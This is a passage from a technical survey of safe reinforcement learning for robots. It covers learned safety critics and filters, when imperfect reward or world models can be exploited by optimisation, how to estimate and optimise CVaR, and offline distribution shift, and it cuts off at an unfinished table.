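The proof is correct, but nobody supplies a value for $m$. Li and colleagues say that they assume the bound without establishing it, and that it is hard to know in general when such a bound holds. They ran their experiments with a margin of zero. Even then, the bound would limit the mistakes if it held, because any action wrongly classified as safe would have a true value between 0 and $m$.

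A sufficient margin could also be very restrictive. Suppose a drone flies along a corridor two metres wide, with $h$ measuring how far it has crossed a wall. A misfit of one centimetre per update with $\gamma=0.99$ could accumulate to a metre, and a margin of one metre would confine the drone to the centre line of the corridor.

The results with zero margin were still good. The average cost over five training runs was 0.0 on a simulated running task, where the cost counts the steps above a speed limit, and 0.5 on a swimming task. Two of the four other methods in the comparison trained against a cost budget of 25. RAC, an earlier method built on the same kind of safety value, averaged 392 on the running task because two of its five runs exceeded the speed limit at almost every step. Estimating the worst moment is evidently not enough by itself to keep the cost low.

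### Learned filters and the perfect filter

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, train a similar critic for a humanoid robot. They call its condition a "learned practical safety estimate instead of a formal certificate" because the discount shifts what the critic converges to and the network has approximation errors. Their filter adds another source of error because it is also a network, and it could be inexact even if the critic were exact. It is trained to change the proposed action as little as possible, with a penalty whenever the critic's estimate for the changed action exceeds the threshold.

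In simulation, a humanoid with 29 joints had to walk near a region reserved for people. With a learned filter, it stayed out of the region in 99.95% of 4,096 runs (two violations), compared with 80.4% without a filter. A simpler hand-designed filter also reached 99.95%, but the robot did its walking task less well. When each run began with a push, the learned filter kept the robot out in 85.5% of runs and the best hand-designed filter in 84.5%. Some of these violations may have been unavoidable because the push left no safe response.

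Zhang and colleagues also tested the filter on a problem with a known solution, in which an object moving along a line has to brake before it crosses a boundary. The full method kept the object safe from every starting point where that was possible. With a quarter of the maximum penalty, the share of safe runs fell from 100% to 0.01%, so even a reasonable critic helps little if the filter network gives its estimates too little weight.

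In another test, they replaced the filter network with a direct search. When the critic rejected a proposed action, the search drew 1,025 random actions and took the closest one that the critic accepted. On a simulated driving task, the share of safe runs fell from 100% to 96.9%, averaged over three training runs. The selection effect may explain part of this drop, because the closest accepted action tends to lie just inside the critic's boundary, where a slight underestimate of risk can let an unsafe action through.

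In Li and colleagues' tests with a simulated quadrotor, by contrast, checking 32 candidate actions instead of 8 eliminated the violations they had observed but made flight less accurate. The results may differ because Li and colleagues use the candidates to estimate whether a state is still safe, whereas the search in the driving task picks the action itself. Both comparisons are too small to settle how much a wider search reduces safety.

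*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a *perfect filter*, the ideal that such filters are meant to approximate. It studies a game in which two robots each try to reach the opponent's end of a small field, and a robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. A perfect filter leaves an action unchanged if it keeps the robot safe whatever the opponent does, and otherwise replaces it with one that does. If both robots use perfect filters, and neither can gain by changing its strategy in the filtered game, then neither could gain by switching to any other safe strategy in the original game.

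This theorem depends on the perfect filter. The other two results in the analysis, that the game is zero-sum and has a well-defined value, rest only on a rule that always assigns the fault to exactly one robot and on standard conditions for such games. Wu, Yang and colleagues use a filter learned by training against a simulated adversary, so the theorem motivates the design but doesn't cover the robots they tested. They call a policy exploitable if an opponent can take advantage of it, which is different from a policy exploiting a flaw in a learned model. They measured exploitability using the strongest opponent they tried, but a stronger one might exist.

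Zhang and colleagues similarly show in a lemma that a perfect filter doesn't reduce the best return a safe policy can achieve. They add that this is not a guarantee for the controller they deployed.

A filter with a margin for critic error cannot be perfect, because the margin protects against underestimates of risk by blocking some safe actions, and a perfect filter must allow all safe actions. A designer who trusts a bound on the critic's error can still meet the safety half of the definition, provided that some action passes, but the theorems that filtering does not reduce performance no longer apply.

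### When a model ranks two policies the wrong way

An agent that optimises a learned model needs the model to rank policies correctly, even if the numbers are off. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true value of a policy and $\hat J(\pi)$ its value according to the model, with higher values better. For safety, the value could be the negative of the expected cost. The model is exploitable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

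$$\hat J(\pi)>\hat J(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi')>J(\pi).$$

An agent that trusts the model would prefer $\pi$, and would be worse off for it.

A model can have errors in its reward or cost function, which defines what counts as good or bad, or in its transition model ("world model"), which predicts what happens next. Skalse, Howe and colleagues studied errors in the reward function in 2022 under the name reward hacking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the 2022 theorems and examines whether they carry over to transition models.

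To exclude uninteresting cases, the paper calls a model trivial if it gives every policy the same value, and calls two models equivalent if they rank all policies identically. A model can have every number wrong and still be equivalent to the true model on a small set of policies. In one example, the policies differ in a single parameter, and mixing 30% of a uniform distribution into every transition does not change their ranking.

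Skalse and colleagues' main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open subset. This means the set includes some policy along with every policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from it. On such a set, two non-trivial reward functions are either equivalent or hackable. A cost function is a reward function with the sign reversed, so the theorem applies to learned costs too.

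Their proof relies on the value of a policy being linear in the rewards. The value is not linear in the transition probabilities, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses a different argument, based on gradients. With the action probabilities as coordinates, each point has a direction in which $\hat J$ rises fastest and a direction in which $J$ does. If these directions differ, some small change to the policy raises $\hat J$ and lowers $J$, and the policies before and after the change form an inversion. An open subset can therefore have no inversions only if the two directions agree throughout it. Because each value is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, the directions then agree for all policies, so $\hat J$ and $J$ must give the same ranking.

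It follows that every non-trivial transition model that is not equivalent to the true one is exploitable on any set of policies that contains an open subset. This includes the set of all policies whose value is within any fixed distance of the best, and the set of policies that are nearly deterministic.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and even when that holds, it may not cover a policy network. If the network has fewer parameters than there are action probabilities to set, the policies it can represent contain no open subset. The gradient argument still works if some parameter change raises $\hat J$ and lowers $J$, but such a change may not exist. The theorem also does not cover a safety critic trained without a world model, because the critic's errors may not match those of any transition model.

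The result for reward functions is more hopeful when the list of policies is finite. Except in a degenerate case that the original statement overlooked, for every reward function there is another that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it, yet never reverses its ranking of the policies. The two differ only over ties, where one rates some policies as equal and the other does not. So a harmless substitute exists, but a designer who has learned a reward function from data can't assume that the learned function is harmless.

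No such guarantee holds for transition models. The paper's counterexample has two states, two actions and three policies, with a reward of 1 for one particular action in each state. One policy always takes the rewarded action, another takes it in only one of the states, and the third never takes it. The policies rank in that order whatever the transitions are. All transition models are therefore equivalent on these three policies, so there is no non-equivalent model that avoids exploitation.

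But nothing is exploitable in this example either, so the paper's claim that "model exploitation persists even in finite policy sets" goes further than the counterexample supports. Exploitation can occur on a finite list of policies, but as the paper says, it is still an open question which conditions on the list and the task would ensure a harmless non-equivalent model.

### The safe horizon

Since small inversions are nearly unavoidable, the paper also examines when a model can avoid large ones. It counts an inversion only if $\pi$ is better than $\pi'$ by more than a tolerance $g$ under the model, but worse by more than $g$ in truth. Let $\delta$ be the largest share of next-state probability that the model misplaces for any state and action. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that count.

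The accumulation bound for critics leads to a bound on the model's error as well. All values lie between 0 and $H$, so misplacing a share $\delta$ of the probability changes the expected next value by at most $\delta H$. After discounting, the error per update is at most $e=\gamma\delta H$, and dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives $\delta H(H-1)$. This is a form of the simulation lemma, which bounds how far a policy's value under a model can be from its true value. The paper uses a tighter version that Lobel and Parr proved in 2024:

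$$|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)|\le B=\frac{\delta H(H-1)}{1+\delta(H-1)}.$$

If two policies form an inversion with both gaps above $g$, the model's errors on the two policies must add up to more than $2g$, so at least one of them exceeds $g$. No such inversion can exist while $B\le g$. Solving for $H$ gives the safe horizon:

$$H^*=\frac{(1+g)+\sqrt{(1-g)^2+4g/\delta}}{2}.$$

If a model misplaces at most 1% of the probability ($\delta=0.01$) and the tolerance is $g=1$, the most that a single step can be worth, then $H^*=(2+\sqrt{400})/2=11$, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.91. Reaching a horizon of 100, or a discount factor of 0.99, with the same tolerance would require a $\delta$ of about 0.0001, which means a model nearly a hundred times as accurate for a horizon about nine times as long.

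The paper's proof that the formula is tight can be read as a safety example. A robot can choose between two gaits. One never falls. The other has a 1% chance of falling at each step, and a robot that has fallen earns nothing more. The model mixes up the two gaits. With a horizon of 11, the safe gait is worth 11 and the other 10, so both gaps are exactly 1. With a horizon of 100, the values are 100 and about 50, so an agent that trusts the model loses about half of what it could have earned, even though the model is wrong about only 1% of the probability at each step.

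For a learned world model, $\delta$ is hard to know because it is a maximum over all states and actions, including those that never appeared in the training data. If the model is completely wrong about even one state and action, $\delta$ equals 1, and with $g=1$ the safe horizon shrinks to two steps. This is true even if the agent never goes near that state, because the formula does not depend on where the agent goes.

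### Whether exploitation does harm

An inversion can be far too small to matter. The gradient argument requires only a tiny change to the policy, so two policies whose true failure rates differ by one in a billion are enough to make a model exploitable.

The agent may also never move towards the worse policy. An inversion exists as soon as the two gradients point in slightly different directions. An agent that takes a small step along the model's gradient, however, changes the true value at the rate

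$$\nabla J(\pi)\cdot\nabla\hat J(\pi),$$

which is negative only if the angle between the gradients exceeds 90 degrees. With an angle of 30 degrees the model is exploitable and yet following it improves the policy. The danger grows as training continues. Once the policy has made most of the improvements on which the model and the truth agree, what remains of the model's gradient may come mainly from its errors, and further optimisation can then lower the true value.

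The simulation lemma also limits the total loss. Let $\hat\pi$ be the best policy according to the model and $\pi^*$ the truly best one. Then

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\big[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big]\le 2B,$$

because the middle term is at most zero. With $\delta=0.01$ and a horizon of 11, an agent that optimises an exploitable model perfectly gives up at most 2 out of a possible 11. That might be acceptable for a delivery robot's punctuality, though not if the 2 stands for collisions.

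A model that ranks every policy correctly can still be unsafe. For example, a learned cost function that halves every cost never reverses a ranking, so it is not exploitable. But under a cost limit, the agent would accept policies whose true cost is up to twice the limit.

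## Learned estimates of the worst outcomes (conditional value at risk)

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases, so it can differ between policies with the same average cost. For the warehouse robot's policies A (one second of contact in 10% of shifts) and B (ten seconds in 1%), the CVaR at $\alpha=5\%$ is one second for A and two seconds for B. The choice of $\alpha$ matters because at $\alpha=10\%$ both policies have a CVaR of one second.

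For a return $R$ the worst cases are the lowest, and the definition is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha F_R^{-1}(u)\,du ,$$

where $F_R^{-1}(u)$ is the $u$-quantile, the value that the return falls below with probability $u$. For a loss the worst cases are the highest, so the average covers the top $\alpha$ instead. With $\alpha=1$, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero it approaches the worst possible outcome.

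### Learning a whole distribution

An ordinary critic outputs one expected value per action, which isn't enough to estimate how bad the worst outcomes are. In distributional reinforcement learning, the network estimates the whole distribution of returns. One common algorithm, QR-DQN, outputs a list of quantiles for each action. With 200 quantiles, the action's 5% CVaR is roughly the average of the lowest ten.

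Training again looks one step ahead. The return $Z(s,a)$ is now a random quantity, and for a fixed policy it has the same distribution as

$$r+\gamma Z(s',a').$$

*Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states that only the true return distribution satisfies this relation in every state. Training compares the network's quantiles with samples of the right-hand side. For the 5% quantile, predicting too high a return carries 19 times the penalty of predicting too low a return by the same amount, so the output settles where about 5% of samples fall below it. Because the samples come partly from the network's own estimates, errors in the tail spread to the estimates for earlier states, as they do in an ordinary critic.

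### Why the tail is hard to learn

At $\alpha=5\%$, a CVaR estimate from 1,000 episodes uses only the worst 50. Suppose that a loss of 100 occurs in 1% of episodes and the other episodes have no loss. The true 5% CVaR of the loss is 20, because the loss occurs in a fifth of the worst 5% of episodes. A sample of 100 episodes has about a 37% chance of containing no losses, which gives an estimate of 0, and about a 37% chance of containing exactly one, which gives the correct estimate. Two losses give an estimate of 40. Even with 1,000 episodes, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 6.

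An equivalent formula for the CVaR of a loss $L$ helps to explain this sensitivity:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\min_z\Big\{z+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(L-z)_+\big]\Big\},$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The best $z$ is the cut-off at which the tail begins. An error in the expected excess over $z$ grows by a factor of $1/\alpha$, which is 20 at the 5% level. The formula also contains a minimum, and an estimate from data picks the $z$ that looks best on the same data. By the inequality for the lowest of several noisy estimates, the estimated CVaR of a loss is therefore too low on average.

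That bias is negligible in this example, but selecting among policies adds a much larger one. If a designer tests ten policies that all have a true CVaR of 20, with 100 episodes each, at least one will have an estimated CVaR of 0 about 99% of the time. A search for the lowest estimate will then pick such a policy. A distributional critic can do better than separate tests if it generalises from losses in similar states, but it can't do this if the data contain no such losses.

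### Static and dynamic risk

Even an agent that knows every distribution exactly can use CVaR in the wrong way. Suppose a delivery robot with $\alpha=10\%$ has a choice of two routes:

- In the alley there is a 10% chance that a van blocks the way. The robot can then wait, at a certain loss of 20, or squeeze past, with a 10% chance of losing 100.
- On the gravel road there is a 10% chance of hitting a pothole, and a robot that hits it has a 10% chance of tipping over and losing 150.

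Static CVaR applies the measure once, to the total loss of the trip. Dynamic, or nested, CVaR works backwards. It replaces the future loss from each state with its CVaR, then takes the CVaR of those values one step earlier.

| Plan | Static CVaR of the loss | Dynamic CVaR of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Alley, squeeze past the van | 10 | 100 |
| Alley, wait behind the van | 20 | 20 |
| Gravel road | 15 | 150 |

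A robot that minimises static CVaR plans, before setting out, to squeeze past the van, because the loss of 100 happens in only 1% of trips and makes up a tenth of the tail. If it recalculates when it reaches the van, the CVaR of squeezing past is 100 and that of waiting is 20, so it waits, even though it has no new information about either option. This reversal is called time inconsistency.

Dynamic CVaR avoids the reversal, but its caution compounds with each step. It treats the overall 1% chance of losing 100 as if the loss were certain, and with more steps it would do the same for far rarer events. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) names the reversal as the main drawback of static CVaR and the compounding caution as the main drawback of dynamic CVaR. If the aim is to limit the average loss in the worst 10% of trips, static CVaR is the version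 that measures that loss.

The usual distributional agent optimises neither static nor dynamic CVaR. In each state, it picks the action with the best CVaR, given how it will act later. It would wait at the van, so it rates the alley at 20 and the gravel road at 15, and takes the gravel road. But compared with the gravel road, squeezing past the van in the alley has a better static CVaR, and waiting there has a far better dynamic CVaR. Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, showed that this standard way of choosing actions can converge to a policy that is optimal in neither sense. This does not always happen, because static and dynamic CVaR coincide if, for instance, only one step is random. Better data would not help in the delivery example, where every probability is exact.

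Lim and Malik also proposed a modified update. According to *Beyond CVaR* (2025), it is meant for special cases where some policy that depends only on the current state is optimal for static CVaR. In general, the agent also has to remember something about the past to act optimally.

### A decomposition that overstates safety

In 2015 Chow and colleagues proposed that the agent keep track of a risk level that changes along the way. The delivery robot starts with a level of 10%. If it takes the alley and meets the van, it is already in the worst 10% of trips, so its level rises to 100% and it should compare plain averages from then on. The robot loses 10 on average by squeezing past and 20 by waiting, so it squeezes past, as it originally planned.

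For a fixed policy, this idea is correct. Let $p_s$ be the probability of reaching state $s$ next, and let $\zeta_s$ be the share of the worst cases that fall in that state. Then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\min_{\zeta}\sum_s \zeta_s\,\text{CVaR}_{\alpha\zeta_s/p_s}(R\mid s),$$

where the shares add up to one and $\alpha\zeta_s\le p_s$. One can picture an opponent who distributes the worst cases over the states so as to make the result as bad as possible. To find the best policy, Chow and colleagues let the agent choose its best action inside the minimum, separately for each risk level. Many later algorithms relied on this step, including one for planning the motion of automated vehicles.

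Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) disproved it in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* with a problem that has a single decision. Higher numbers are better, and $\alpha=50\%$. The agent starts in state A or state B with equal probability. In B it receives 10. In A it chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that yields −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6.

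If the agent takes the certain 0, the worst half of all cases is the half that starts in A, so the CVaR is 0, the highest any policy can achieve. If it gambles, the worst half consists of 20% of all cases at −50 and 30% at 10, which average −14.

Let $\zeta$ be the share of worst cases that the opponent places in A. The certain option gives $10-10\zeta$, and the gamble gives the larger of $10-60\zeta$ and $90\zeta-50$. If the agent may answer each $\zeta$ with the better action, the opponent's best choice is $\zeta=0.6$, where both actions give 4, so the algorithm reports a CVaR of 4. But a real agent has to commit to an action, after which the opponent can choose $\zeta=1$ against the certain option and $\zeta=0.4$ against the gamble. Because the algorithm rates the two actions equally at $\zeta=0.6$, a tie-break decides whether the actual CVaR is 0 or −14. A finer grid of risk levels doesn't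 remove the difference between the reported and actual values.

Hau and colleagues suspect that the mistake went unnoticed because the formula works for evaluating a fixed policy. They also prove that a similar decomposition is valid for value at risk, the $\alpha$-quantile. But value at risk ignores how bad the outcomes beyond the quantile are. In the example with a 1% chance of loss, the 5% value at risk is zero no matter how large the loss is.

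Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explain where the gap comes from. They prove that the algorithm's value for a policy that depends on the risk level is never below the policy's true CVaR. Any error therefore makes the policy look better than it is, and a search for the highest value favours policies whose CVaR is greatly overestimated. This is the same effect as choosing the action whose risk is most underestimated, but it can occur without noise in the data.

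Their worked example adds a third action in A. The algorithm's policy takes the most cautious action there if the risk level is 0.5 or less. But if the policy takes that action, the true worst half of cases all start in A, which would make the risk level 1, and at that level the policy takes a different action. No assignment of risk levels satisfies both conditions, so the algorithm never evaluates the true worst case. In this example, that led to too much caution, because the new action had a better CVaR.

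The same problem removes a main attraction of the method, that one training run would yield the best policy for every starting level. The best plans for starting levels of 25%, 50% and 75% all reach A with a risk level of 50%, but each needs a different action there. Godbout and Durand advise training a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

### The Guarded Maze

CVaR can also keep an agent from learning anything useful, as *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) showed in a small simulated maze. The agent loses one point per step, up to 32, and gains 16 for reaching the target. A short path passes through a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes a widely varying number of points, averaging 32. Across all episodes, the guard lowers the short path's return by 6.4 points on average, less than the extra steps of the long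 path would. The short path therefore has the best mean return, but the long path has the best 5% CVaR because it avoids the guard.

| Agent | Mean return | 5% CVaR of the return |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, ignoring risk | 4 | −63 |
| QR-DQN, ignoring risk | 3 | −73 |
| QR-DQN, CVaR only when acting | −32 | −39 |
| QR-DQN, CVaR in training and acting | −32 | −32 |
| GCVaR | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

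A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy directly, making actions that preceded high returns more likely. GCVaR does this using only the worst 5% of each batch of episodes. CeSoR is Greenberg and colleagues' own method. The comparison has no error bars, so the difference between −63 and −73 may mean little, but the difference between −32 and −7 is large.

An agent that avoids the guard but never reaches the target scores −32. The agent that applied CVaR only when acting did worse than that in the tail. Its learned distributions described a policy that ignores risk after the current step, but it chose by CVaR at every step, so the distributions were wrong for the policy it followed. Greenberg and colleagues describe the result as noisy and apparently meaningless. Using CVaR in training as well removed this mismatch, but the agent still scored only −32.

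The reason is clearest in GCVaR. During its training, up to half of the episodes in a batch reached the target by the long path, but none was ever among the worst 5%, so the algorithm never learned from them. Soon nearly all of the worst episodes scored −32, and without differences between their scores the algorithm had no direction in which to improve. Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success, and they prove that larger batches don't solve it. If 25% of episodes tie for the lowest return, the chance that the optimiser is trained on even one better episode in a million steps, with batches of 400 episodes, is less than one in ten million.

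CeSoR starts with $\alpha=100\%$, to learn from all episodes, and lowers $\alpha$ to 5% over the first 80% of training. It also makes difficult conditions more frequent in training, which in the maze means placing the guard more often and raising the payment. Both changes are necessary in the maze. With the gradual schedule alone, the agent settled on the short path before it became cautious. With the harder conditions alone, it learned only from the worst episodes and overlooked successful ones, as GCVaR does. In a driving simulation with $\alpha=1\%$, where the agent follows an erratic car, GCVaR had a worse CVaR than an agent that ignored risk. CeSoR reduced losses in the worst episodes by 28% compared with the other methods.

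### Optimising the right quantity

Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 how to optimise static CVaR without risk levels. Their method uses the formula with the cut-off $z$, and Hau and colleagues' counterexample does not affect it. For a fixed $z$, the agent minimises the expected excess $\mathbb{E}[(L-z)_+]$, which is an ordinary average. The state must include the loss so far, an addition called state augmentation, because the best action can depend on how close that loss is to the cut-off. An outer search then finds the best $z$.

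For the delivery robot, the best cut-off is 0. The expected excess is 1 for squeezing past, 2 for waiting and 1.5 for the gravel road. Dividing these values by 10% gives the static column of the table. At the van, the robot compares an average of 10 with an average of 20 and keeps to its plan.

State augmentation corrects the objective but not errors in the learned return distribution. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) shows that if the return distribution is close to optimal, a grid search over the starting value of the extra variable loses only a bounded amount of CVaR. But when a neural network has been trained on few failures, it is hard to know how close its distribution is to optimal.

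In Bäuerle and Ott's formulation, the agent also gets no feedback until the end of the episode. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* that, because the method's update contains no reward along the way, the only bounded estimate that satisfies it is zero in every state. They instead reward the agent at each step with the change in its shortfall relative to the cut-off. This leaves the best policy unchanged and makes the correct values the only bounded solution.

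Muni and colleagues round the extra variable to a grid with spacing $\Delta$ and prove that the resulting policy's CVaR is within

$$\frac{\gamma\,\Delta}{(1-\gamma)\,\alpha}$$

of the best possible. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\alpha=5\%$, that is 1,980 times the spacing. This bound covers only the error from rounding. In their experiment, a simulated robot crossed a small map with craters, and the version that learned from samples agreed closely with exact planning at most risk levels. The algorithm stored its values in a table, so the experiment doesn't test how the method copes with a network's errors.

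A spectral risk measure replaces CVaR's sharp cut-off with weights that count each outcome at least as much as any better one. A simple example is half the mean plus half the 5% CVaR. These measures also count outcomes outside the tail, which CVaR leaves out. *Beyond CVaR* uses distributional reinforcement learning to find policies that are optimal for static spectral risk measures. In the Guarded Maze, the half-and-half measure would give doing nothing a score of −32, the short path about −30 and CeSoR's policy −2.5, so doing nothing would no longer beat the short path. The score still depends partly on the same poorly learned tail, although an error there counts for less.

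### Getting more data about the tail

An agent that avoids everything with a bad estimated tail may never find out that some of those estimates are wrong. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (2019) therefore makes the agent optimistic about what it doesn't yet know, by moving some probability in the learned distribution from the lower tail to the upper one. The agent then tries uncertain actions and learns their true distribution, and the method converges to the best CVaR. *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Ma and colleagues, 2022) also uses optimism, and bounds the agent's total loss during learning, relative to the best policy.

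Optimism is the only repair so far that corrects the learned distribution by collecting data where it is uncertain. It does so by deliberately underestimating risk during training, which is acceptable in a simulator but could be dangerous on a real road. It also helps only with failures that the agent can find by trying different actions. If the danger comes from rare conditions such as ice, even an agent that explores widely will seldom encounter it.

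CeSoR addresses this case by simulating difficult conditions more often. Suppose that the loss of 100 in the earlier example occurs whenever there is ice, and that the simulator can raise the frequency of ice from 1% to 20%. A hundred episodes then contain about 20 losses, each of which counts for a twentieth of its normal weight in the estimate to correct for the change. The standard deviation of the estimated CVaR falls from about 20 to 4, and the chance of seeing no loss becomes negligible. But the designer has to know that ice matters and how often it occurs on real trips. If the designer assumes 1% and the true frequency is 2%, the true CVaR is 40, but the estimate will stay close to 20 however many episodes the simulator runs.

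## What happens when the agent leaves the data the criterion was trained on

Any learned risk criterion can be wrong in situations that were rare or absent in its training data. For example, a risk estimate learned in a driving simulator with too little ice is accurate for the simulator but wrong for real roads. Optimisation alone can lead the agent into such situations, because a new policy visits different states and takes different actions from the policy that produced the data (policy-induced shift). Moving the agent to an environment that differs from the training environment can do the same (deployment shift).

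### From the error on the data to the error under the policy

Let $d_D(s,a)$ be the share of the training data with state $s$ and action $a$, and $d_\pi(s,a)$ the share of its time that a policy $\pi$ spends there. The density ratio $w(s,a)=d_\pi(s,a)/d_D(s,a)$ is then the factor by which the policy visits this pair more often than the data do. If the data contain everything the policy visits, the average size of the approximation error under the policy is

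$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[|\varepsilon|\big]=\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[w\,|\varepsilon|\big]\le \Big(\max_{s,a} w(s,a)\Big)\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[|\varepsilon|\big].$$

The equality only reweights the average, and the inequality replaces every ratio with the largest one. If the policy visits a pair that is missing from the data, the ratio is infinite and the bound is useless. When the ratios are known, the same reweighting can be used to estimate the risk of a new policy from a safe policy's data.

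Suppose a critic has an error of 1.0 on 1% of the data and none elsewhere. Its average error is 0.01, and a test on fresh data from the same source would give the same result. For a policy that spends all its time in that 1%, the density ratio there is 100 and the critic's average error is 1.0, the maximum the bound allows. If the critic estimates the probability of failure and the error is negative, it assigns a probability of 0 to a failure that is certain.

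Most policies would do better than this worst case. One that moved to another part of the data would encounter no error. But if the criterion underestimates risk in the bad 1%, an agent that seeks low estimated risk is more likely than a random policy to end up there.

Density ratios can also grow quickly over an episode. Suppose the policy that collected the data turned left or right with equal probability at each of ten junctions, and the new policy always turns left. At each junction, the new policy is only twice as likely as the old one to turn left. But only about one in 1,024 recorded episodes reaches the place the new policy ends up after ten left turns, so 10,000 episodes would contain about ten visits to it.

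### Learning from a fixed dataset

An agent that keeps interacting with its environment can correct some of these errors. If it enters a state because the critic underestimates the risk there, it may fail, and the failure becomes training data. In offline learning, the agent learns only from a fixed dataset. This avoids accidents during training, but nothing corrects the critic's estimate for an action missing from the dataset.

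The critic's update makes this worse if its target takes the lowest estimate over all possible next actions, because that estimate often belongs to an action that is missing from the data. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, avoid this by using only recorded actions. Their critic estimates the value of the worst future step, where a safe step is −1 and a violation is 25, and they treat an estimate of zero or less as safe. A second network learns to give each state a value near the low end of the estimates for its recorded actions, because its training penalises values that are too high nine times as heavily as values that are too low.

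This is less optimistic than taking the minimum, and can be quite cautious. Suppose half of the recorded actions in a state are perfectly safe, at −1, and half lead to a violation, at 25. The state's value $V$ settles where $0.9\,(V+1)=0.1\,(25-V)$, so $V=1.6$. The method therefore classifies the state as unsafe even though safe actions are available. By the same calculation, about 74% of the recorded actions would have to be safe for the method to classify the state as safe.

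### Staying close to the data

Behaviour regularisation limits policy-induced shift by penalising the policy for departing from the behaviour policy, which produced the data. A common measure of the departure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the density ratio under the new policy. Because it is an average, it can be small even when the ratio is large in a few places. In the example with the bad 1%, a policy that spends 5% of its time there has a divergence of only 0.04, but its average error is five times the average error on the data. A policy that spent all its time there would have a divergence of 4.6 and receive a much larger penalty.

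Staying close to the data does not keep an agent safe if the data contain unsafe behaviour. Keswani and colleagues tested their method on 26 simulated driving and movement tasks, whose datasets mix safe and unsafe episodes. Plain imitation of the data exceeded the cost limit on every task.

Their own method, FOCAL, trains a network to reproduce a recorded action $a$ while shifting it slightly in a better direction. Where the critic considers the situation safe, the shifted action $\hat a$ minimises

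$$\|a-\hat a\|^2-\lambda\,\hat Q_r(s,\hat a),$$

where $\hat Q_r$ is the estimated return. Where the critic considers it unsafe, estimated risk takes the place of return, with the sign reversed. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat a=a+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\nabla\hat Q_r(s,\hat a),$$

so if the slope of $\hat Q_r$ never exceeds $L$, the shifted action lies within $\lambda L/2$ of the recorded one. If the slope of the risk estimate is limited too, that estimate can rise only by a bounded amount. But it can still rise above zero, and the bound says nothing about the true risk. As Keswani and colleagues point out, it also applies to the training target and not to the actions that the finished network generates.

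In use, FOCAL generates 16 candidate actions, discards those with an estimated risk above zero, and takes the remaining action with the highest estimated return. Its average cost stayed within the limit on all 26 tasks. On one navigation task, though, the average was 0.65 times the limit with a standard deviation of 1.10 over three training runs, so at least one run must have exceeded the limit.

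More candidates did not make FOCAL less safe in these tests, despite the selection effect. On a simulated hopping task, increasing the number of candidates from one to 16 lowered the cost from 0.40 times the limit to zero. A likely reason is that all candidates come from a network that imitates the data, so a wider search doesn't take the agent much further from the data.

The critic still misjudged many of the actions FOCAL chose. Keswani and colleagues counted a step as unsafe if a violation followed at any later point in the episode. On the three tasks where they measured this and violations occurred, the critic rated the action as safe in 12.5%, 22.1% and 25.7% of unsafe steps. Some of these actions may have been safe in themselves, with a later mistake causing the violation. Even so, FOCAL evidently achieved its low average cost without a critic that recognises nearly every danger.

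Keswani and colleagues also trained FOCAL on only the lowest-cost fifth of the episodes, which contain fewer violations. The cost stayed at zero on all three tasks they tried, but the return fell by almost half on one and by two thirds on another. The zero cost is encouraging, but removing the costly episodes also removed much of the unsafe behaviour that the policy could imitate, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of having fewer violations to learn from.

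### How critic error enters the policy update

The way a policy learns from a critic affects how much the critic's errors matter. Many offline methods use advantage-weighted regression, which imitates recorded actions and weights each one by $e^{\hat A/\tau}$. The advantage $\hat A$ is the estimated value of the action minus that of the state, so actions with higher estimates get more weight, and a lower temperature $\tau$ favours them more strongly. FOCAL instead moves its actions along the critic's slope. Keswani and colleagues prove a theorem comparing the two rules.

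Suppose the error in the advantage is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, where the randomness comes from repeating the critic's training. The error then multiplies the weight by a random factor with

$$\text{mean}=e^{\mu/\tau+\sigma^2/(2\tau^2)},\qquad \text{variance}=e^{2\mu/\tau+\sigma^2/\tau^2}\big(e^{\sigma^2/\tau^2}-1\big).$$

For the slope-based rule, the variance of the whole update is at most

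$$\lambda^2\,F\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat a}\big[\sigma^2(s,\hat a)\big],$$

where $F$ measures how strongly the network's actions respond to its parameters, and the average runs over the actions the network generates. The first variance grows exponentially with $\sigma^2$ and the second bound only in proportion to it. With $\mu=0$:

| Error $\sigma$, in units of $\tau$ | Mean of the factor on the weight | Standard deviation of the factor | Bound for the slope-based rule, relative to the first row |
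|---|---|---|---|
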